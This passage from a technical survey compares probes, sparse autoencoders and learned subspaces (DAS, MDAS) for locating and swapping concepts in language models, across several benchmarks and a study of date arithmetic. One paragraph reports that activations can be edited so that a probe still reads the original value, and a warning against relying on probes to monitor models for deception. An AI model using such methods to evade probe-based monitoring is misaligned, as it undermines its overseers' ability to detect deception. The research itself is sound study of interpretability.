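RLAP's subspace produced the source's country in 56% of trials and left the other attributes unchanged in only 38%. Both problems also appeared in the three-number example in the section on probes. DAS had by far the highest Cause and the lowest Iso. If we checked only whether the country changed, DAS would look like the best method, even though it also changed most of the other answers.

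The 78% probe accuracy comes from layer 7 and the swaps from layer 16, so it can't be compared exactly with the Cause scores. For the other types of entity, both come from layer 7. A probe identified a new laureate's field (physics, literature and so on) in 82% of cases, and RLAP's swap changed the field in 54.0%. A probe identified an object's size in 86% of cases, but RLAP's swap changed the size in only 28.5%. DAS did no better, at 24.0%, so the probe was probably not the problem. The model may get an object's size partly from tokens or layers that the swap didn't change.

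On new verbs, by contrast, the past-tense classifiers were right 0% of the time, because nearly every verb has its own past tense and the right answers had not appeared in training. RLAP's swap still produced the source verb's past tense in 87.3% of trials, but it left the other attributes unchanged in only 15.8%. As with DAS, the subspace seems to have contained most of the information that identifies the verb.

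With new templates and familiar entities, probe accuracy was 99% or 100% for all 23 attributes. This is the memorization that Hewitt and Liang warned about. A linear classifier can easily separate a few hundred entities in a space of 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels. These accuracies are almost no help in choosing a subspace. For a city's language, the probe was 100% accurate, but RLAP's swap had a Cause score of 43.0 and an Iso score of 36.8.

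### How much plain DAS leaks

Averaged over the six attributes of new cities, DAS had a Cause of 73.0 and an Iso of 51.3, so its swaps disturbed the other attributes about half of the time. MDAS had a lower Cause, 57.1, but a much higher Iso, 89.8. A researcher who wants to change an attribute and doesn't mind side effects would still do better with DAS.

Leakage was worse with new templates. DAS changed the country in 89.3% of trials but left the other attributes unchanged in only 17.7%, which is close to the effect of swapping the city's whole representation. The settings can't fully explain this, because Huang and colleagues chose DAS's subspace size by its Disentangle score, which rises with Iso. However, the loss that trained the subspace had no term for keeping the other attributes unchanged.

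On Nobel laureates with new templates, RLAP beat DAS by 60.1 to 46.5. This looks like a win for probing, but the attributes show a more complicated picture:

| Attribute | RLAP: Cause | RLAP: Iso | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| award year | 0.4 | 88.1 | 18.4 | 42.7 |
| birth year | 0.8 | 90.3 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| country of birth | 67.3 | 54.4 | 72.8 | 37.1 |
| field | 67.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 | 30.2 |
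| gender | 61.0 | 94.0 | 72.7 | 88.0 |

About 70% of RLAP's lead over DAS comes from the two year attributes. RLAP's swap almost never changed either year, so it scored nearly the same as an empty swap. DAS's swap for birth year scored worse than an empty swap because it rarely produced the right year and disturbed the other attributes. RLAP's lead on the laureate's field, by contrast, comes from a swap that worked 67.3% of the time and left the other attributes unchanged far more often than DAS's did. A probe's subspace can therefore isolate an attribute better than one from DAS when DAS isn't trained to avoid leakage. MDAS scored 69.2 on laureates in the same test and had a higher Disentangle score than RLAP on every attribute.

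### Attributes that no method separated

Huang and colleagues also checked which attributes changed together. When they swapped the subspace that DAS had found for the continent, the time zone changed to the source's in 62% of trials. This makes sense, because time zone names usually start with a continent, as in "Europe/Paris". With DAS, the continent and the time zone changed along with every other city attribute. MDAS mostly prevented this.

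Even with MDAS, country was hard to separate from language, and latitude from longitude. Changing one attribute in either pair tended to change the other. Language and continent could be separated. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods (RLAP, DBM, MDBM, DAS and MDAS), which have quite different training objectives. This suggests that the entanglement is in the model's activations and is not a product of one method's training. But all five methods were applied at the same token and layer, so the two attributes might be separate elsewhere.

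The Iso score hides this kind of failure because it averages over all the other attributes. MDAS's subspace for language had an Iso of 86.4. If the other four attributes had always stayed the same, the country could have changed in as many as two thirds of the trials and the score could still have been that high. Detecting a particular side effect requires looking at the result for that pair of attributes.

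The experiment doesn't show why these pairs are hard to separate. Most cities in a country share its language, so the model may work out the language from the country, and changing the country should then change the language too. Huang and colleagues describe such side effects as "seemingly unavoidable". Latitude and longitude must be hard to separate for a different reason, because latitude doesn't determine longitude. The model might store a city's position in a form that doesn't split into the two coordinates, or it might store the city's identity and recall both numbers from it.

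How well MDAS separates attributes also depends on the layer. Huang and colleagues trained it to find the country at different layers and tested it on new cities. In the earliest layers, Cause was low. The subspaces found there didn't carry over to new cities, perhaps because the activation mostly reflected the tokens of the name and the model hadn't yet retrieved facts about the city. From layer 8, Cause was fairly high, but Iso was only about 0.5. By layer 16, Iso had risen to about 0.8, and Disentangle was highest at that layer.

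The model may first gather its information about a city with the attributes mixed together, then separate them over the next eight layers. If the same holds for other entities, testing verbs, laureates, objects and occupations only at layer 7 may have understated how well their attributes can be separated. But later layers don't always give better results. In GPT-2 small, Chaudhary and Geiger found that DAS's scores fell after layer 7, which they attribute to the model moving its knowledge away from the city's token.

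### Does the benchmark favor DAS?

One objection to these results is that DAS is trained on what the benchmark measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a later benchmark that also tests DAS, that DAS features "are trained to maximize the faithfulness metric". On RAVEL, the loss for DAS is a smooth version of Cause, and the loss for MDAS is a smooth version of Disentangle. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, and RLAP only to remove a label, so DAS and MDAS should be expected to score higher.

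Results on held-out data partly address this. MDAS scored 60.1 on entities and 65.6 on templates that were not in its training data, so it can't have just memorized which swaps should give which answers. Optimizing the metric also doesn't guarantee a good result, since the swaps MDAS learned for verbs had little effect, with an average Cause of 8.8 on new verbs. And every method got some help from the metric, because Huang and colleagues used Disentangle to choose RLAP's number of dimensions and the settings for PCA and the SAE.

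But testing on held-out data doesn't correct for the different amounts of help the methods had in training. RLAP learned only from attribute labels, whereas DAS could also use the model's later layers, and MDAS was also given the right answers for the other attributes. The gap between MDAS and the SAE therefore reflects both the quality of the methods and the difference in supervision, and RAVEL can't separate these effects.

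Comparisons between methods with the same supervision are more informative. MDAS and MDBM share their examples and their Cause and Iso terms, but MDBM can swap only whole neurons, while MDAS can swap any direction. MDAS scored 6.4 points higher on new entities and 11.7 points higher on new templates. In the same comparison without the Iso term, DAS beat DBM by 4.3 and 7.5 points. Differences in supervision can't explain these gaps, so they are good evidence that Llama2-7B spreads these attributes over combinations of neurons. DAS also beat MDBM, by 56.5 to 53.7 on new entities and 57.3 to 53.9 on new templates, even though DAS trains only for Cause and MDBM trains for both halves of the score. Being able to use any direction mattered more here than training on the whole metric.

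Whichever method is trained on Cause, a high Cause score shows only that swapping a subspace is enough to change the answer. The subspace may not hold everything the model stores about the attribute. Karvonen and colleagues note that changing a few SAE features can change a model's behavior even if the concept is spread over many features.

Chaudhary and Geiger deal with the unequal supervision by using DAS as a skyline, an estimate of how well any set of linear features could do on the task, and comparing the SAEs with individual neurons instead. Training on the metric is an advantage for a skyline, since the aim is to find the best score that a subspace can reach. The gap between another method's score and the skyline then measures how much room that method has to improve. A low skyline suggests that the attributes may not be separable by any linear subspace at that location, as on new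 verbs, where neither DAS nor MDAS scored above 52.

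## Later benchmarks of probes, sparse autoencoders and learned subspaces

RAVEL's scores come from a single model released in 2023, and its SAEs had a simple design and little training data. Some other studies have tested the same facts about cities with different models or better SAEs, and others have tested different concepts, such as grammatical number or the carry in addition.

### Four public SAEs on GPT-2 small

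Chaudhary and Geiger searched GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, for features that would change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. The model has learned about few cities, so they put five worked examples in each prompt and kept 40 cities whose names are a single token. Pairing these cities gave 1,600 swaps for each attribute.

Chaudhary and Geiger tested four SAEs that other groups had released. OpenAI's SAE keeps only the most active features for each input and sets the rest to zero. Joseph Bloom's has the standard design that RAVEL used. Two from Apollo Research were trained with an extra term that penalizes changes in the model's output when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. For each SAE, Chaudhary and Geiger trained a mask (the DBM method) to choose which features to swap. They trained the same kind of mask on neurons for comparison,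 and DAS learned a rotation and a mask together. The table gives Disentangle scores.

| Features | Layer 1: country | Layer 1: continent | Layer 5: country | Layer 5: continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAEs | 54 and 59 | 52 and 57 | 44 and 44 | 39 and 40 |

The OpenAI SAE seems to match the neurons, which hardly separated the two attributes. When the mask's target was the country, it swapped 89% of the neurons at layer 1. The model then gave the right country in 96% of trials but kept the original continent in only 46%. When the target was the continent, the mask swapped just 12% of the neurons. The country stayed the same in 97% of trials, but the continent was right in only 48%. Copying nearly all or nearly none of the neurons gets the continent right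 only when the two cities share one, which probably accounts for most of the 46% and 48%. The OpenAI SAE's results follow the same pattern, with country and continent scores of 95% and 51% when the target was the country, and 97% and 49% when it was the continent.

Replacing activations with SAE reconstructions also damaged the model's knowledge, even without a swap. At layer 1, the OpenAI SAE's reconstruction preserved 95% of the answers, Bloom's preserved only about half, and one Apollo SAE's preserved 1% or less. The last figure may be an error, because swaps through the same SAE gave the right country in more than 80% of trials.

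DAS scored about 95, so a rotation can separate the two attributes for these 40 cities. This is weaker evidence about other cities, because the test swaps paired the same 40 cities in new combinations and because Chaudhary and Geiger trained the rotation, which has about 590,000 entries, on only 1,120 swaps per attribute. On RAVEL's new cities, the best method scored 74 for the country.

### The same facts in newer models

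Mueller and colleagues included RAVEL's cities in MIB and tested Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B on them. Part of MIB compares methods for locating a variable from a causal model: DAS, a swap of the whole activation, and DBM masks over neurons, PCA components or SAE features. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two large public collections. These baselines don't include a linear probe. MIB also has a public leaderboard that scores new methods on a private test set.

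In MIB's version of RAVEL, the variables are a city's country, continent and language. Half of the base prompts call for the target attribute, and half call for one that should stay the same. The IIA is therefore close to a Disentangle score, and a swap that changes nothing should score about 50. DAS trains on this mixture, so it learns to leave the other attributes alone, as MDAS does. Mueller and colleagues tried every layer at the last token of the city's name and at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the IIA at the best layer.

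| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Mask over neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Mask over PCA components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Mask over SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

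The ranking is much the same as in RAVEL, with DAS first, neurons second, and SAE features and PCA components behind. DAS's lead over neurons ranges from 2 points on country to 14 points on continent, both in Gemma. Country is again the hardest attribute to separate. DAS's best score for it, 67, is only about 17 points above what an empty swap would get.

SAE features don't improve on neurons in either model. At the best layer they score a point higher in two columns and lower in the other four, and averaged over all layers they score lower in all six.

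The scores also depend on the source prompt. DAS finds the country well in Gemma at layers 18 and 19 when the prompt calls for a different attribute of the source city. Scores are generally lower when the prompt is a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the city, and the signal is then clearest at the last token of the city's name in the middle layers.

### Do better SAEs separate attributes better?

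RAVEL's SAE might have done badly because the SAE was poor, or because a linear classifier chose the wrong features from it. Karvonen and colleagues addressed both problems in SAEBench, a suite of eight measures of SAE quality. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, with between 20 and 1,000 active on a typical input.

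The RAVEL measure uses the 500 entities and 90 templates that the model handled best, with three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). A mask selects the features to swap. It is trained on 7,000 examples, half of the Cause type and half of the Iso type, and tested on 3,000 others. MDAS combined with a mask reached a Disentangle score of 0.87 on this version, an estimate of the best possible result. This is much higher than MDAS's average in the original RAVEL benchmark, partly because this version leaves out the hardest cases, such as verbs, latitudes and years.

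After the swap, MIB adds back the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Karvonen and colleagues leave this error out because adding it back often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02. The score probably drops because the error still contains some of the base's own attributes, which work against the swap.

The standard SAE design, which Huang and colleagues used, did worse on the RAVEL measure than every other design, so RAVEL's original SAE score probably understates what newer SAEs can do. The Matryoshka SAE did best when 40 to 200 features were active. Its training requires small groups of features, nested inside larger groups, to reconstruct the activation on their own. It also led on four of the other measures, although it reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than some other designs. It therefore looks mediocre by the standard most SAE research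 has used, which is reconstruction at a given number of active features.

Making an SAE larger improved its reconstruction and made single features easier to interpret, but it made most designs worse at separating concepts. One reason could be feature absorption. An SAE with separate features for "India" and "Asia" would activate both on Mumbai, but the sparsity penalty favors learning one feature for "India" and another for "Asia except India", so that only one is active at a time. This would be a serious problem for a swap with Mumbai as the source. Swapping the "Asia except India" feature, which is zero, would not transfer "Asia", and swapping the "India" feature would transfer the country as well as the continent. No choice of these features could therefore change the continent alone. Matryoshka SAEs show much less absorption as they grow, probably because their small groups of features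 have to contain general concepts such as "Asia".

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether deleting features removes a concept. They trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely partly on gender. They then deleted the 20 features most closely tied to gender and checked whether the classifier could tell professors from nurses in balanced data. Matryoshka SAEs beat other designs by 30 to 40% on this test and on absorption. They had no such advantage on the deletion test in Pythia-160M, which may represent professions and gender less clearly.

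RAVEL scores were higher when more than 400 features were active, far above the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that limiting an SAE to few active features forces each one to combine several concepts. But researchers who want to read an activation feature by feature usually prefer fewer active features, so the best SAE for swapping attributes may not be the best one for reading them. Similarly, a probe restricted to one SAE feature predicted concepts clearly better than a probe restricted to one neuron, but MIB found no advantage for SAE features over neurons in swaps. MIB did not test Matryoshka SAEs, so a better SAE design might still beat neurons in swaps.

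### Variables other than facts about cities

Four more tasks in MIB test whether the ranking depends on factual knowledge. Two are multiple-choice tasks. MCQA contains simple questions about the colors of objects, with the answer stated in the prompt, and ARC contains school science questions. The causal model first computes the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Source prompts that change both the position and the letter show whether a method fails to separate the two variables. The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over all layers.

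| Variable | DAS | Neurons | PCA | SAE | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA, letter | 94 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 77 |
| MCQA, position | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| ARC, letter | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| ARC, position | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Addition, carry | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |

DAS scores highest in every row, and SAE features score 6 to 14 points below neurons. Averages across layers are more useful here than best-layer scores, because even the weakest method reaches 100% for the letter at its best layer. This happens because the model computes its answer directly from the last token's activation after the last layer, so swapping that whole activation always transfers the letter. PCA may do poorly on MCQA because the dataset has only about 100 examples, too few to estimate the main directions of variation.

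The researchers chose the size of each DAS subspace based on how many dimensions they expected the variable to need. They used 16 dimensions each for the position and the carry, but half of the residual stream for the letter, because a model uses many dimensions to represent tokens. They did not search thoroughly for the best settings of any method, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

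The most informative failure is on the carry in two-digit addition. Suppose the base is 17 + 25, which has a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which has none. Swapping the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama, DAS did well on pairs that had the same tens digits but different carries, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. But in such pairs, changing the carry also changes the tens digit of the answer, here from 9 to 8, so a subspace that holds the answer's tens digit passes the test too. With 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, that subspace would copy the 7 from 77 and produce 72 instead of 32. When Mueller and colleagues used randomly chosen pairs, DAS failed completely. They conclude that the subspace probably holds the tens digit, and that the models may have no carry variable or may store it nonlinearly.

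Every method scored at chance on the carry in Gemma. DAS averaged 31 and neurons 33, one of the few cases where DAS doesn't lead. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, whereas Llama reads a whole number as one token, so the two models may well add in different ways.

The last task is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Earlier research found four attention heads that steer the model away from repeating the subject, "John", and that carry both the subject's position in the sentence and its identity. The causal model uses these two variables to predict the difference between GPT-2's scores for the two names. MIB measures the squared error of that prediction after a swap, so lower is better. DAS had an error of 2.20 for the position and 2.08 for the identity, compared with 2.22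 and 2.35 for neurons, and 2.45 and 2.82 for swapping whole heads. These gaps are hard to interpret because an error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.4 points, nearly as large as the change of about 1.5 that the causal model predicts when the identity changes.

### A single direction for each grammatical feature

Unlike most of these comparisons, CausalGym includes an ordinary probe. Arora and colleagues ran its 29 linguistic tasks on nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each method had to supply a single direction for the swap. Each task used 400 training examples and 100 test examples.

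Their score measures how far a swap moves the model from the base's answer to the source's:

effect = ln [ (p(base answer) / p(source answer)) before the swap × (p(source answer) / p(base answer)) after the swap ]

If "is" is nine times as likely as "are" before the swap and "are" is nine times as likely as "is" after it, the effect is ln 81, or about 4.4. A swap that does nothing scores 0. Arora and colleagues took the score at the best token position in each layer and averaged these scores over layers.

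One of the methods was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other. The result is the direction c from the section on probes. Another was linear discriminant analysis, which for two classes gives the direction Σ⁻¹c, as the least-squares probe does. The "probe" in the table below is a logistic regression.

DAS had by far the largest effects, but it is also the only method whose training uses the model's output. To find out how much this contributes to its effects, Arora and colleagues adapted the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang. They kept the same classes but replaced the expected answers with unrelated words, so the expected answer might be "dog" after a singular subject and "give" after a plural one. The model should have no existing association between these words and the subject's number. They defined selectivity as the effect on the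 real task minus the effect on the control task.

| Pythia model | Effect: DAS | Effect: probe | Effect: difference-in-means | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: probe | Selectivity: difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
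| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS loses its lead after the control, which measures the effect it can achieve with arbitrary words. The probe is ahead in models with 160 million parameters or more, and difference-in-means is also ahead of DAS in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In the 1-billion-parameter model, DAS can achieve roughly two thirds of its effect with arbitrary words. Its selectivity falls in the largest models, possibly because larger activations give it more directions to choose from.

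This doesn't show that the probe found the direction the model uses. A probe learns only which examples belong together, so renaming the answers doesn't change it. The control therefore subtracts almost nothing from the probe's score, and sometimes adds to it, because the swap can make the arbitrary answer less likely. But DAS is retrained to produce "dog" and "give", and may find a different direction from the one it found for "is" and "are". Selectivity measures what DAS can do when there is nothing to find. It is a good reason to distrust a large effect on its own, but it doesn't show whether the direction for "is" and "are" was an accident.

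How well a probe does in a swap also depends on how it is fitted. In the 1B model, linear discriminant analysis had an effect of 0.29, compared with 3.66 for logistic regression and 0.03 for a random direction. A large part of the gap is probably due to the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ in linear discriminant analysis. It gives more weight to directions in which activations hardly vary, so a swap along the resulting direction moves the activation very little. Logistic regression and difference-in-means avoid much of this problem.

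Probes and DAS agreed much better on which positions mattered. One task requires the model to learn that "any" can follow "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" but not "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed". In the 1B model, both methods showed information about the negation moving to the word "that" in the early layers, then to "has", then to the main verb. The probe's effects were smaller, but they were largest at mostly the same positions. DAS also found effects in a newly initialized copy of the model, as in Wu and colleagues' test with a random LLaMA.

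### Concepts that occur together

The minimal pairs in CausalGym keep everything but one feature constant, so its score can't detect leakage. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied several concepts at once. (Aaron Mueller is the first author of both this paper and MIB.) They wrote a grammar that generates sentences with four labels:

- voice (active or passive)
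- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

The grammar produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. The researchers repeated some sentences to control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then trained probes and several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

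They first measured how well the learned features track the concepts. For each concept, they found the feature whose activity correlates best with the label, and averaged these correlations. Probes clearly beat the SAEs until the correlation between the two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9, though the probes' scores began to fall above 0.5. Case 1 in the section on probes, with a correlation of 0.8, falls between these two values. An SAE trained on the differences between paired sentences, in which some concepts change, scored steadily even when the two concepts always occurred together. SAEs that other researchers had trained on ordinary text did about as well as most of those trained on the generated sentences.

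Most SAE features predicted only one concept, but most concepts were spread over several features. A probe typically needed about 10 features before its accuracy stopped improving. This is a good result by the usual standards, because each feature seems to have a single meaning.

Then the researchers steered the model by changing a feature's value while it ran. If each feature represents one concept, steering the best feature for tense should change only the tense. But it often changed several concepts, even in the most favorable setting.

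The features hardly interacted. Suppose steering the domain feature makes science wording 30 points more likely and positive wording 10 points more likely, while steering the sentiment feature makes positive wording 40 points more likely and science wording 5 points more likely. If the features don't interact, steering both adds 35 points to science wording and 50 to positive wording. Each feature still changes both concepts, even though the effects add up exactly. Mueller, Lee and colleagues therefore argue that researchers have to test both whether each feature changes only one concept and whether the features interact, since neither result predicts the other.

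Steering a feature that predicts only one concept can still have side effects, because the result depends on the later layers. The direction the feature adds to the activation may overlap with directions that later layers use for other concepts, even if those concepts never activate the feature. Also, the best feature for a concept holds only part of it, so steering that feature creates a combination of values that the later layers may rarely receive.

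### When the score or the training decides the winner

As on RAVEL, DAS nearly always comes first when methods are scored on whether the model gives the expected answer after a swap, and probes come first when the score is correlation with a concept's label, but each method is trained on the measure where it leads. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which direction the model uses. The clearest example is CausalGym, where the order changed when Arora and colleagues subtracted the score DAS could achieve with arbitrary words.

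The results for SAEs and neurons are easier to trust because SAE features and neurons were selected with the same masking method and the same examples. In GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, SAE features did no better than neurons. Better SAEs could change this, given how much the Matryoshka design improved scores on the RAVEL measure. DAS beat both in nearly every test, which fits RAVEL's evidence that models spread attributes over combinations of neurons.

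How ordinary probes rank is less clear. MIB, SAEBench's RAVEL measure and the GPT-2 small study all leave them out. RAVEL tested a probe for leakage but had no control with arbitrary answers, while CausalGym had that control but did not measure leakage. Probes might therefore do better against DAS than they did in RAVEL if the comparison corrected for DAS's flexibility, or worse than they did in CausalGym if it counted leakage.

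## Direct comparisons of probe directions and causal subspaces

Some studies compare the methods more directly than a benchmark does, by taking a probe's subspace and a causally trained subspace from the same layer of the same model. They measure how much the two subspaces overlap, and remove or swap each one to see how the model answers.

### Reading a date and counting the days

Fadnavis and colleagues made this comparison with questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" Their main model was Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Because December 31 is next to January 1, they placed the 365 days of the year on a circle and trained the probe to predict each day's two coordinates, the sine and cosine of its angle. This gives a two-dimensional subspace. At layer 1, the probe explained 98% of the variation in those coordinates.

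At the same layer, they trained a four-dimensional subspace on 232 duration questions and tested it on 100 others. They call it a DAS subspace, but "ablation-trained" is a more accurate name because they trained it by ablation, not by swaps. Ablating a subspace means subtracting the activation's projection onto it, so the activation has no component left in that subspace.

Ablating the probe's subspace lowered the model's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, or about two questions out of 332. Ablating the ablation-trained subspace lowered it from 42% to 0%. As a control, ablating a random four-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy by 0.04 points on average over 25 such subspaces. In three other models, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, ablating each model's own ablation-trained subspace lowered accuracy by 44 to 51 points, while ablating random subspaces lowered it by at most 0.2 points.

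The effect is also fairly reproducible. Five training runs from different random starts gave subspaces 12 to 34 degrees apart, and ablating any of them left accuracy between 0 and 2%.

### Why random subspaces are nearly perpendicular

The average angle between the probe's subspace and the ablation-trained one was about 88 degrees, almost the same as two random subspaces of this size would give.

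The reason is easiest to see with single directions. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so if the vector points in a random direction in n dimensions, each squared entry is 1/n on average. Each entry is also the cosine of the angle between the vector and that axis. Since we can rotate the coordinates to make any fixed direction an axis, the squared cosine between two random directions is also 1/n on average. In three dimensions, this corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, the typical cosine is 1/48, which corresponds to an angle of 88.8 degrees.

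The average squared cosine between a random direction and a k-dimensional subspace is k/n, because the subspace has k axes with which the direction can align. The average is also k/n for the angles between two random k-dimensional subspaces, which are found by pairing the closest directions first, then the closest of those that remain. The typical angle is 88.3 degrees for k = 2 and 87.6 degrees for k = 4. Fadnavis and colleagues confirmed these values by drawing thousands of random subspaces.

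An average angle of 88 degrees rules out a large overlap, since the average would have been about 44 degrees if one of the probe's two directions had also been in the ablation-trained subspace. But the angle is a poor guide to what happens when a subspace is removed, as the study's own comparison of methods shows. All the subspaces below come from layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, and all except the probe's have four dimensions.

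| Subspace removed | Angle to the ablation-trained subspace | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.6° | 0.04 |
| Probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| INLP (repeated projection) | 88.1° | 0 |
| LEACE (least-squares erasure) | 86.8° | none (gained 1) |
| PCA (highest variance) | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| Largest gradients | 85.3° | 5–6 |
| Ablation-trained | 0° | 42 |

The LEACE and PCA subspaces lie at almost the same angle, but removing the LEACE subspace did no harm, while removing the PCA subspace cut the model's accuracy by nearly half. The gradient subspace is the closest, yet removing it reduced accuracy much less than removing the PCA subspace did. Fadnavis and colleagues derive a formula that links the angle to the damage, but it assumes that activations vary equally in every direction. In their data on dates, about 12 directions hold most of the variation, so a small overlap with one of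 those could matter more than a larger overlap elsewhere.

They also report a specificity ratio, the damage from the ablation-trained subspace divided by the damage from random ones. For Gemma 2 2B it is 1,050, or 42 divided by 0.04. The 0.04 is not reliably different from zero, so the difference of 42 points is more useful than the ratio.

### A subspace trained to do damage

DAS trained with swaps searches for a subspace that makes the model give another input's answer. The procedure in the supplement to the date study uses no second input. Each training step removes the current subspace from the activations, runs the model on a duration question, and computes −log p for the correct answer.

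The paper says that training minimizes −log p, which would produce a subspace the model can easily do without. But the final values it reports are between about −71 and −119, and −log p can't be negative. Elsewhere the paper calls the procedure "ablation-maximising". Training therefore almost certainly ran the other way, looking for the directions whose removal most lowers the probability of the correct answer.

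The direction whose ablation does the most damage need not carry any information about dates. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the start date and a second number that is always 10. Later layers read the date from the first, but they produce sensible output only while the second is above 5. Ablating the second number ruins every answer, but swapping it changes nothing because it is 10 in both the source and the base. A date probe and DAS would both pick the first number, while training for maximum damage could well pick the second. The probe and the ablation-trained subspace would then be perpendicular, even though the probe found the direction the model reads the date from.

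Some evidence suggests that something similar happened in Gemma. After the ablation, the model's answers no longer began with a number, not even a wrong one. The loss on the correct answer rose by about 69, whereas a model that guessed evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a loss of only about 12.5, so the ablation did much more than remove information about the dates. The ablation-trained subspace accounted for about 5% of an activation's squared length at the names of months, but 13% at the space after a month and 11% at the final "is". Removing it took away 19% of an activation's length, about five times as much as removing a random subspace. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines interventions that produce activations unlike natural ones.

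Other evidence counts against the idea that the subspace only supports the model's output in general. Ablating it left the model's top choice unchanged on all 20 trivia questions, on sums such as "What is a plus b?", and on 85% of ordinary sentence completions. On 240 other prompts without dates, accuracy fell by 3.3 points on average, and the whole drop came from questions about what remains after some items are taken away. The token embeddings closest to the subspace were those of January, February and March. The size of the ablation alone doesn't explain the damage, since ablating 50 SAE features removed 58% of the activation's length but lowered accuracy by only 11.5 points. The subspace therefore seems to matter specifically for questions about dates, but the experiments don't establish which variable it holds.

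A swap could test that. If the base question is about March 15 to June 22 and the source question is about April 15 to June 22, swapping a subspace that holds the start date should change the answer from 99 to 68. The closest experiment in the study moved activations along the ablation-trained subspace by three times the average difference between dates 180 days apart, and adjusted them along the probe's directions so that the probe would still read the original date. By the study's measure, the model's mechanism was then off by 71 days and the probe by only 5.7. Fadnavis and colleagues take this as a warning against using probes to monitor models for deception or other dangers. The warning is fair for an attacker who can edit activations, but the result is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the experimenters set the probe's reading themselves, and any probe can be fooled that way.

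### The probe's side of the comparison

Ablating the probe's subspace does little harm. This finding doesn't depend on how the other subspace was trained, so it is better supported than the other half of the result. But three features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it.

The first is the layer. The paper opens with a probe at layer 20, but its main interventions are at layer 1 of a model whose layers run from 0 to 25. Fadnavis and colleagues chose layer 1 because dates were easiest to decode there. Activations this early still mostly reflect the tokens themselves. If an experimenter removes two directions from which the day of the year can be read, the words "March" and "15th" remain recognizable from other directions, and later layers can work out the date again. In a separate analysis with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of activation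 patching, the largest effects were at layer 24 and layer 1 ranked near the bottom. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses a date representation that forms later. Fadnavis and colleagues also trained probes at all 26 layers and found angles close to 90 degrees throughout, but they compared every probe with the same ablation-trained subspace from layer 1.

The two subspaces differ in their training data as well as their objectives. The probe was trained on activations from statements of single dates, while the ablation-trained subspace was trained on the duration questions. In those questions, the probe's subspace made up less than 0.2% of the activation's squared length at every token, though a direction that small can still carry information, as h3 did in Case 3.

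The model gets only 42% of the questions right without any intervention. It may not be computing durations reliably, in which case neither subspace could show how it does so. The finding also weakened with different wording. Ablating the subspace lowered accuracy by 36 points on one evaluation of the original type of question, but by 9 points on another type, where accuracy started at 17.5%. A test on single-digit addition avoids the low baseline, since Gemma answered every question correctly without intervention. Ablating the probe's subspace changed nothing, while ablating the trained one lowered accuracy to 32%. But this test had only 25 prompts, so four trained directions could fit them closely.

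The LEACE result in the table supports the study's argument. Ablating a probe's directions can leave other copies of the concept behind, but the model lost nothing after LEACE either. However, the target was only the date's position on the circle. Erasing the identity of all 12 months would take 11 directions, and LEACE removed four, so the model could still distinguish the months.

A probe's accuracy may also be weak evidence of learning. In Pythia 1.4B, probes explained 96% of the variation in the date's coordinates before the model had been trained. Random weights turn different dates into different activations, and a probe with thousands of weights can fit a circle to those activations.

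### Comparisons that use swaps

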